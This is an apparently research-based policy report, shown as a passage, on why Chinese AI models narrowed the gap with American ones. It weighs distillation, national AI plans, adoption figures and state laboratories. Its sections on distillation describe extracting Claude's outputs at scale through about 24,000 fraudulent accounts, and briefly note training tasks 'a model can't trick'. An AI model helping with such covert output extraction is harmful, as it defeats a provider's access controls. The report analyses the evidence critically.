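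Training on another model's outputs costs less than developing a skill from scratch because another lab has already paid for the failed attempts. A lab that develops a skill itself needs problems, a way to score attempts and computing power for the many attempts that fail, or must pay experts to write out solutions. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes Western labs as also distilling, but from people. They pay billions of dollars to companies such as Scale and Surge, which hire specialists to solve tasks and record their reasoning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese developers were attracted by being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

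The quantities can be small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/4,300 of the pre-training of DeepSeek V3. But the student must already have had its own pre-training, and its size limits what it can absorb, as the results for Qwen models trained on R1's outputs show:

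| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA's questions have four possible answers each, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the smallest student model did little better. But it kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, which, like AIME, is a set of competition problems. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through familiar problems more easily than knowledge. Allowing for such differences, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. This would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove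 it.

Distillation can't replace a lab's own reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* therefore treats distilled examples as a "cold start", which gets a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. This can matter a lot on hard problems, because a model trained with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. But DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without such examples, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. This worked, though less efficiently. It is harder to build varied tasks and scoring programs that a model can't trick.

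Even choosing which model's outputs to train on takes research. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models this way, and that a smaller model's outputs often work better.

### What followers learn without distillation

A lab can benefit from a leader's results without training on its models' outputs. Before OpenAI released o1, a lab that spent heavily on long reasoning risked the idea not working. The release showed that it did work, and several labs soon followed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

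Knowing what kind of model to build also saves a lab money. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1's low cost and early release are weak evidence of distillation, because that knowledge alone would have cut DeepSeek's costs and sped up its work.

Copying leaders gives followers only a limited advantage. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy what worked. A new training run may also take three months, and the leader keeps improving its models during that time. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their methods. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese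 open models.

### The accusations and the evidence for them

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought programming, tool use and other agent skills, while DeepSeek sought reasoning and also used Claude as a grader. MiniMax evidently valued the newest outputs, because it switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

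Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model, came to about 20 billion. According to Interconnects, 150 billion tokens or more could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but DeepSeek's share was negligible. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that were enough to distil R1 into Qwen models. The comparison is loose, because the Qwen models had far more to learn than DeepSeek's own, but it suggests that token counts alone won't show how much DeepSeek gained.

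Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers, but its post doesn't include the records others would need to check this. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the post to argue for export controls. Its figures may also underestimate total distillation, since they cover only the distillation of Claude that Anthropic detected.

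In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "core" of their development strategy.

The agencies inferred this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much the data improved its models, and the advisory doesn't measure that improvement.

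The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer still. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, which came out that December, but then the period they give is wrong. This error makes the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though it doesn't make the whole accusation false.

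The documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence that distillation is common, because the researchers described it themselves. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it and used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan wrote that they had trained a small model on plans generated by GPT-4o so that it could coordinate AI agents. Neither example involves a flagship Chinese model, so they aren't evidence of how much the models closest to the frontier gained.

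The two governments discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne, American officials warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official said Washington believed that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In public, Beijing has called the accusations baseless and the threatened sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

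### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

Six days after Moonshot launched K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked in reply that the company must have set a Guinness record. Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

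Xia's dates are wrong. scaling01 puts 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* also dates Fable 5 to June. In 37 days a lab could add new examples to the last stages of post-training, but it could hardly pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and then complete all the later stages. Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3. Older Claude models are a more plausible source, since five months before K3's launch Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

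Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that K3's performance came from its architecture (胡 (2026), in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*). But a new architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because architecture determines how efficiently a model learns, not where its training examples come from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Some Chinese models do call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to distillation. That would be evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but it wouldn't show how much the text helped.

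### Attempts to estimate the effect

Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index between August and October 2025. This timing is consistent with training on American models' outputs having contributed, because the US agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025 and those of Alibaba and MiniMax in late 2025. The index also emphasizes programming and agent skills, which Anthropic says the companies were seeking.

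Reinforcement learning explains the pattern about as well, since a lab can use it to train for such tasks without a teacher model. The acceleration also didn't show up on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, where Chinese progress nearly stopped that autumn. If distillation was improving Chinese models at the time, it improved only some of their skills.

Comparing developers gives another reason for doubt. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, and Anthropic's post didn't mention Z.ai. Yet Moonshot and Z.ai rose fastest on Artificial Analysis' index. If the quantity of Claude's outputs had driven progress, MiniMax should have risen fastest. The comparison is only suggestive, because Z.ai may have used other American models or used Claude undetected.

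A second line of evidence is that Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than would be expected from its general scores. The Decoder proposed that Moonshot had trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. This would explain why K3 is weak in that particular area rather than in general.

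But K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no reason to block research-level mathematics. Moonshot may have focused on programming and office work, which customers pay for. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weak in hacking too, although Anthropic attributed less than 1 percent of the exchanges to DeepSeek. A better test would give K3 two sets of equally difficult security tasks, one that Claude's safeguards allow and one that they block. A large drop on the blocked set would support The Decoder's explanation, especially if Chinese models with little exposure to Claude did about equally well on both sets.

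DeepSeek's researchers reportedly forecast a nine-month lag without distillation, which implies that access to American models' outputs shortens the lag by three to six months. This is the only estimate from inside a Chinese developer that is given in months. It is hard to reconcile with Interconnects' judgement that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible, unless DeepSeek relied on other American models or used Claude more heavily after February.

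American companies tightened their defences against distillation in late 2026 and the gap widened, but this is weak evidence that Chinese models had depended on distillation. In December, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index, before Artificial Analysis introduced a harder one with more private tests at the end of October (祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*), so the fall in rank mostly reflects the new test. It could still be a sign of distillation, because skills learned from another model's outputs may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but tuning to well-known benchmarks would have the same result.

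The evidence suggests that distillation had a moderate effect, shortening China's lag by months rather than years. The effect seems larger in programming and agent tasks than elsewhere, and it varies by developer. The evidence doesn't support the American claim that distillation was the main reason for the catch-up, but it can't rule that out, because only the companies know what went into their models.

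### Homegrown and US-derived capability

In their December 2026 essay, tilmanr and Schaeffer count distillation as one of several American sources of Chinese capability. The table below lists the sources they name. The effects in the last column are inferences from how each source works.

| Part | Source | Likely effect if American access closed |
|---|---|---|
| Homegrown | Domestic computing power, researchers and data | No direct effect |
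| US-derived | Distillation | No examples from new American models, but those already collected remain |
| US-derived | Smuggled chips | Existing chips keep working, but the stock grows more slowly |
| US-derived | Purchased tasks for reinforcement learning | Existing tasks remain, and Chinese suppliers have to make new ones |
| US-derived | Espionage and returning researchers | Knowledge already gained remains but goes out of date |
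| US-derived | American models as tools for researchers | Labs lose these at once and switch to weaker Chinese models |

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. Using the tool this way speeds up research even if none of Claude's text goes into training.

Closing access to American models would slow China's future progress but would not affect its existing models. If both countries were improving at the same rate, and a share s of Chinese progress depended on this access, losing that share without replacing it would increase China's lag by about 12 × s months a year. The lag would grow by three months a year if s were one quarter, by six if s were one half, and hardly at all if s were close to zero.

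Nobody knows how much of the catch-up comes from training on American models' outputs. mtslive's *America First* suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones, and says current estimates are speculation. If Chinese labs lost access to American models' outputs, they would find replacements. They could distil one another's models, or pay Chinese experts to write training examples, which would cost more and take longer. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies, which have their own data. On that view, an independent lab like Moonshot has more to lose than Alibaba.

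Chinese labs would keep a follower's advantage even if they could no longer train on American models' outputs. As long as American companies announce what their models can do, Chinese labs will learn which directions are worth trying.

### What distillation means for the claim about the state

Progress that Chinese developers owe to distilling American models isn't a result of state support for research, because American companies paid for the discoveries behind those models' outputs. The US agencies believe Beijing probably knew of the distillation campaigns, but that doesn't mean it organised them. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, according to AsiaOne, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. The aim is to help manufacturers adopt AI by making it cheaper and easier to use.

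Distilling well is a research skill that public universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, helped to develop, so the state can fairly claim some credit for the technique. But the capability that distillation transfers still comes from the teacher model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

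Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used some of its effort and its access to an American model to meet the state's political requirements, which do nothing for capability.

A small role for distillation wouldn't prove that state coordination explains the catch-up either. If distillation accounted for a quarter of it, private research, foreign chips and the follower's advantage would still account for part of the rest, and state coordination could explain only what remained.

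## What does the Chinese state coordinate, and has it raised adoption?

China's national plans call for better models and wider use, but nearly all their numerical targets concern sales or use. Adoption has grown fast, though most of the growth in public use during 2025 came before the government set its main adoption targets. The government's influence is clearest where companies need a permit or a public contract.

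### What the national plans promise

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024. In August 2025, the State Council (2025) issued opinions on the initiative, setting targets and telling ministries and provinces how to pursue them. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026, sets national priorities until 2030 and includes AI Plus as one programme among many.

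| Document | Research | Adoption | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Eight fields of basic theory and eight key technologies | AI in manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and defence | Core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 |
| AI Plus (2025) | Model architectures, more efficient training and use | Science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation | "Penetration" of smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |
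| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Model architectures, algorithms, AI chips, basic software, general AI | The same six fields as AI Plus | None in its chapters on AI |

Research was a serious part of the 2017 plan, whose fields of basic theory included machine learning, swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Unsupervised learning and natural language processing, which later mattered greatly for language models, appeared on long lists without special priority. It would be unfair to blame the planners, since Google introduced the transformer only that year. But the lists show why research is hard to plan from above. A government can spread its money over many directions or concentrate it on a few, and in 2017 nobody could be sure which few to choose.

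The industry targets are easier to check. The plan aimed for a "core industry" of 400 billion yuan by 2025, and China Daily reported that the AI industry had already passed 700 billion in 2024. The newspaper may have used a wider definition, so the margin is uncertain. Sales are also better evidence of adoption than of research. The plan set no measure of success for its 2025 research goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI".

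AI Plus puts less emphasis on research than on adoption. The opinions begin with six fields of use, and even the first, science and technology, is mostly about using AI to speed up other sciences. One of the supporting measures that follow concerns models directly and promises support for "underlying model architecture innovation" and more efficient training. Others cover data, computing, open-source software and education, which help both users and researchers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, but the target applies only to devices and agents. The opinions set no comparable target for research.

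The Five-Year Plan devotes more space to research. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, the government promises "improvements in AI model architectures and algorithm optimization" and better training methods, and commits to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate list of frontier sciences includes AI chips and research on "key algorithms", such as interpretability and decision-making.

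In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert views, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its predecessor. The increase shows that AI has become much more important to the government, but not whether officials see it mainly as a subject of research or as a tool. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) still found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models were doing.

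### The whole-nation system

The "new whole-nation system" is the Chinese government's name for concentrating resources on technologies it considers strategic. Officials choose a problem, bring together public laboratories, universities and companies to work on it, and support them with money and purchases. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that AI is now part of this system. In Johnson's account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the breakthroughs on a large scale.

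The Five-Year Plan mentions several ways of distributing the work. In an open competition, officials publish a problem and qualified teams bid to solve it. In a "race-track" selection, several teams work on the same problem in parallel. The government also wants to try prizes, and subsidies that it pays only after the work is done. These methods make officials less likely to back the wrong team, but officials still choose the problem.

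The plan promises "unconventional measures" for technologies in which China depends on others: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models come under the next heading, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a frontier field in need of better theory. The most urgent part of the whole-nation effort therefore affects models only indirectly, through chips and software. That is a sensible priority for a country short of advanced chips, but it helps model research only if better chips reach the developers.

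The plan also calls for letting leading companies that carry out state projects choose their technical approach and partners and decide how to divide the money. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that this emphasis on companies amounts to an admission that an old problem is getting worse. Many Chinese discoveries come from state universities and institutes, which struggle to pass them on to companies. The leading model developers mostly don't have this problem because they do their own research.

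### How national goals become local programmes

The State Council sets goals but rarely runs programmes itself. Ministries write programmes for their sectors, and provinces and cities add their own plans and money. Four months after the AI Plus opinions, the industry ministry (MIIT) and several other agencies completed a programme for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). Its goals include selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) followed in April. CSET notes that the energy programme covers how power companies should use AI but not how to supply AI developers with electricity.

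Local officials have their own reasons to support the state's priorities. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and describes provinces and cities competing for talent and industry. A participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, said that the priorities in a five-year plan usually affect whether provincial leaders are promoted. If so, even a brief mention in the plan can influence how a good deal of local money is spent.

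Johnson describes what several places did with this freedom:

- The city of Beijing issued measures in May 2023 to pool computing power, create open datasets for pre-training and fund research on large-model algorithms. It also wanted to find new routes to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems.
- Anhui province co-hosted a contest in the city of Wuhu that drew more than 300 project teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects in the province.
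- Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of general AI in Ulanqab, a data-centre city. More than 120 companies took part.
- Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025 that divided general AI into five subfields, including robots, science and brain-inspired intelligence.

Beijing's measures are the closest of the four to core model research, and Moonshot and Z.ai are based in the city. But the measures came six months after ChatGPT, so they were a response to the American breakthrough. Anhui subsidized companies for moving there. Attracting companies is a normal aim of regional policy and doesn't require any advance in research.

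Local support can also be too brief for research. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, about 80 percent of the competition for state industrial support takes place at the local level. Support lasts only one year in 34 percent of industries and more than a decade in about a quarter. These figures cover Chinese industry in general. A one-year grant can pay for a factory machine, but a laboratory may need several years of funding to test a new architecture.

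### Does Beijing want artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Five-Year Plan uses the term 通用人工智能, which literally means "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Translators disagree about whether it refers to AGI.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that it does not. In Chinese official documents, the term refers to AI that can do many kinds of task but need not equal human intelligence. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, reads the plan the same way. She also notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 omitted the subject, which suggests that officials consider it worth exploring but not urgent.

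Johnson translates the term as AGI and traces the goal back to 2017, but the evidence from that year is weak. The 2017 plan mentions data-driven mathematical models of 通用人工智能, which Johnson renders as "general artificial intelligence" and DigiChina's translators as "common AI". Johnson also cites the plan's aim of AI with strong "generalization capabilities", but in machine learning, generalisation is the ability to handle examples that were not in the training data, which any useful model needs. A government meeting in June 2025 used the same word, 通用, to distinguish general models from models for particular industries, which supports reading the term as general-purpose AI rather than AGI.

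The correct translation depends on the document, and sometimes the context points to AGI. In 2020, the city of Beijing helped found a public institute to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials put AI adoption ahead of frontier research. In testimony published by Brookings, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers focus on efficient models, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. VandeHei calls China "obsessed with state control and adoption". Johnson objects that Beijing treats frontier research and adoption as two parts of one strategy. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones", and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seek advances in basic theory, methods and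 tools as well as applications.

Johnson is right that the government wants both, since all three national documents include research on models. But the case for AGI as a top priority relies partly on the ambitions of company leaders, which aren't state policy. The head of Alibaba, for example, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The deadlines and percentages in the national documents are for adoption.

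Some of the government's most ambitious hopes for general AI also lie outside the research that closed the gap. The city of Beijing looked for new paths to general AI in robots and brain-inspired systems, and the Five-Year Plan promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science. The Chinese models nearest the frontier are large language models, which the government also supports. If robots or brain-inspired systems turn out to be the better route, the government will have chosen well, but that choice can't explain the progress so far.

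### How the state promotes adoption

Pilots are meant to help a technology move from a working prototype to normal use. AI Plus provides for national pilot bases, where companies in an industry can share a platform for developing and testing applications. It also calls for rules that tolerate failed trials, so that managers have less reason to avoid new technology.

China's Finance Ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper than they are when public buyers compare bids. A Chinese product priced at 120 yuan would count as 96 and beat a foreign one at 100, although the buyer would still pay 120. A Chinese product could therefore win while costing up to 25 percent more. Charles Sun of Yale, who described the proposal for DigiChina, says that Z.ai adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because large public contracts require it in practice.

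Standards make it easier for buyers to switch suppliers and to know what a product can do, while subsidies lower the price for users. Luong reports that the Chinese government subsidises access to models through online services and the purchase of licences, partly because Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software. A subsidy can lead a hesitant company to try a useful tool, but it can also fund use that would stop when the subsidy ended.

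Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, show how permits and rules can raise adoption. A company can't legally run them on ordinary roads until the government changes the rules. According to the law professor Angela Zhang, also writing for DigiChina, Chinese regulators authorised pilot services in limited experimental zones, then gradually added rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By March 2026, robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities. In the US, commercial services had permission in only six cities, although companies such as Waymo had begun testing years earlier.

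Zhang attributes China's speed to a hierarchical political system, which can coordinate legislation, permits and local trials once leaders decide that an industry is strategic. The state's contribution is clear here, because the services couldn't operate without its permission. But the number of cities is a rough measure of adoption, since it doesn't show how many cars operate or how many people ride in them. The Chinese figure may also include trials that aren't fully commercial. And permits help the deployment of driving software more than they help research on language models.

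### How many people and companies use AI?

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, publishes the most detailed series on public use of generative AI. Its figures imply that about 249 million people in China used it in December 2024. The number rose to 515 million, or 36.5 percent of the population, by June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). It reached 602 million, or 42.8 percent, in December 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu.

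China gained about 266 million AI users in the first half of 2025 and 87 million in the second. Most of that year's growth came before the State Council issued its opinions in late August, so their targets can't explain it. The AI Plus initiative was already under way and may have contributed, but DeepSeek's success fits the timing of the jump better. The company released R1 in January, and China Daily reported that its app attracted more than 30 million daily users worldwide within 20 days of its launch. Still, growth might have slowed even more after August without the opinions, since the most eager users had already joined. AI Plus is also aimed at companies and public services, not only individuals.

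Comparisons with the United States contradict one another. CSIS compiled surveys by the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft, and Luong gives a later figure from Microsoft:

| Survey | What it counts | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Organisations using generative AI | July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey | Regular use of AI at work | March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
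| Microsoft | People using AI | Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| CNNIC | People using generative AI | December 2025 | 42.8% | Not covered |

SAS reported that Chinese organisations were well ahead of American ones in adopting AI, but that American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. More Chinese organisations may therefore have been trying AI than relying on it.

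CSIS reads the McKinsey survey as showing that regular use of AI for work is more common in Greater China (25 percent) than in North America (15 percent). But a further 31 percent in Greater China and 42 percent in North America used AI both at work and privately, so the lower figures probably count only people who use it just for work. If so, the share using AI at work was about the same in both regions, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America.

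Microsoft's and CNNIC's estimates of AI use in China differ widely. CSIS converted an earlier Microsoft estimate of 15.4 percent into 150 million Chinese users. On the same basis, Microsoft's later estimate of 16.3 percent would be about 159 million, just over a quarter of CNNIC's number. Luong notes that Microsoft's data cover China less well than other countries, so its figure is probably too low. CNNIC's figure may overstate adoption if it includes people who rarely use AI. Comparing CNNIC's 42.8 percent for China with Microsoft's 28.3 percent for the United States therefore doesn't show that China is ahead. CSIS doubts that China has any advantage in adoption.

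In physical industry China leads by much more. It had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS. But many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI, so this is mainly evidence of automation rather than AI adoption. China is behind in cloud computing, which companies often need to use large models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cited a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States.

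None of these surveys measures progress towards the AI Plus targets, which concern devices and agents. The opinions also don't define "penetration". If it means that a phone has an AI assistant, manufacturers can raise it by installing one on every new model, whether or not owners use it. A ministry that has to find 1,000 benchmark factories will very likely meet that target. Local governments have already built data centres to meet targets without enough regard for demand, and according to Luong, some regions with generous subsidies used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

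Useful adoption should save time or money, or improve a service. Luong describes a Guangdong factory that improved quality inspection by using AI to analyse camera images. This reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan a year, a real but modest benefit from a single factory. The public's most common uses are probably simple, since 80.9 percent of generative AI users told CNNIC that they used it to get answers to questions.

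AI adoption in China has risen. The state has clearly helped with robotaxis, and has plausibly helped in public services and subsidised factories. The figures on everyday use by the public are not good evidence that China is ahead of the United States, which had no programme like AI Plus.

### Does adoption improve the models?

Even if the state helped only adoption, research might benefit indirectly. Luong argues that adoption in China improves models through two feedback loops.

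In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese developers publish their models, users around the world download and modify them, and other developers build on the results. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By the end of the year, users had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. For example, ByteDance adapted a Qwen model to describe videos, and its version became the most downloaded model on the site late that year.

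The second loop takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to a task such as inspecting products. Using the model generates data that nobody could collect from the internet. Those data improve the model, and the manufacturer can then give it harder tasks. The state supports this loop with subsidies for adoption and, since 2023, with accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset.

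Luong also describes obstacles to the loops. China's data security law makes it hard for large apps to share personal data with other developers, and censors keep deleting Chinese webpages. Tang Jie, a Z.ai co-founder, wrote in 2025 that high-quality Chinese data was scattered and had become a leading bottleneck for better models.

Both loops are plausible for small models, and most of Luong's evidence concerns small models and robotics. A model that spots faulty parts can improve a great deal with data from one production line, and it doesn't need the best chips. Luong concludes that China could gain a lasting advantage independently of the race at the frontier. That is a good argument for the economic value of adoption, but it does little to show that adoption advances frontier research.

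Adoption could help a frontier developer through revenue, data or outside improvements to its open models. Revenue is the simplest of these, but Chinese developers earn little per user. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, so Moonshot had to sell about four times as many tokens for the same income. Anyone can also run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Junyang Lin complained that Chinese labs spent most of their computing power on serving customers, so more adoption may leave less for research.

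Developers can learn from user data where their models fail and which tasks people care about. But when a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer doesn't automatically see that data. If use improves frontier models, American developers should gain the most. ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, more than twelve times DeepSeek's 451 million. In a RAND study that Luong cites, American models received 93 percent of visits to leading American and Chinese chatbots.

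Feedback through open models has the best support, because Chinese labs have adopted one another's methods. But this sharing depends on researchers publishing their findings, and would work even if few factories or consumers used the models. Luong's example of a lab refining another's base model is DeepSeek's use of R1 to improve a Qwen model. There, a frontier model improved a smaller one. For adoption to feed frontier research, improvements would have to pass from smaller models to frontier ones.

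No frontier model clearly shows that having more users improves capability. DeepSeek built R1 before its app became popular. By December 2025 it had the most visited Chinese chatbot website, yet in April 2026 its V4 Pro scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot, whose consumer product is much less prominent. The architectural advances in V4 and Kimi K3 came from the developers' own experiments and from published research. But the developers keep most of their training data secret, so users' conversations may have helped in post-training without outsiders knowing.

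The most promising candidate is work on Chinese chips. If public buyers insist on models that run on Huawei hardware, developers have a reason to adapt their models to it, as DeepSeek did with V4, and what they learn may later help them train models. But American export controls gave developers the same incentive, so this work can't be attributed to procurement rules alone. Engineers who adapt models to weaker chips also have less time for other research.

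## Have state laboratories and universities advanced frontier models?

State laboratories helped Chinese researchers build large language models before ChatGPT existed, and public universities trained most of the people who now work on them. But the models that narrowed the gap with the United States came from companies. Of these companies, Z.ai has the closest ties to a state laboratory. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have ties that are weaker or run mainly through universities.

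### Four public laboratories

The Chinese government used to pay for AI research mostly through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) described a shift towards large laboratories that pool money, computing power and people from government, universities and companies. It suggested that this "big science" approach might suit large models better because they cost so much to train.

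| Laboratory | Founded | Backers | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | November 2018 | Science ministry; Beijing's government and party committee | Basic research, with general AI as an explicit aim | WuDao models, a large text collection, image and video models |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | March 2018 | Provincial-level government | Joint research with universities in China and Singapore | A share in PanGu-α; computing for Baidu |
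| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | September 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Basic AI research | A share in the BaGuaLu model |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | City of Shanghai | Basic research and open models | InternLM and other open-weight models |

Zhejiang Lab's mix of state, university and company has become a standard form, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Shanghai and other coastal cities have laboratories of this type, which vary in size and ability but all involve the government.

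The laboratories also advise the state. Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory, led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Politburo in 2018, according to The Wire China. Government ties can also lead to US export restrictions, which Peng Cheng faces because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

### How their models compared with private ones

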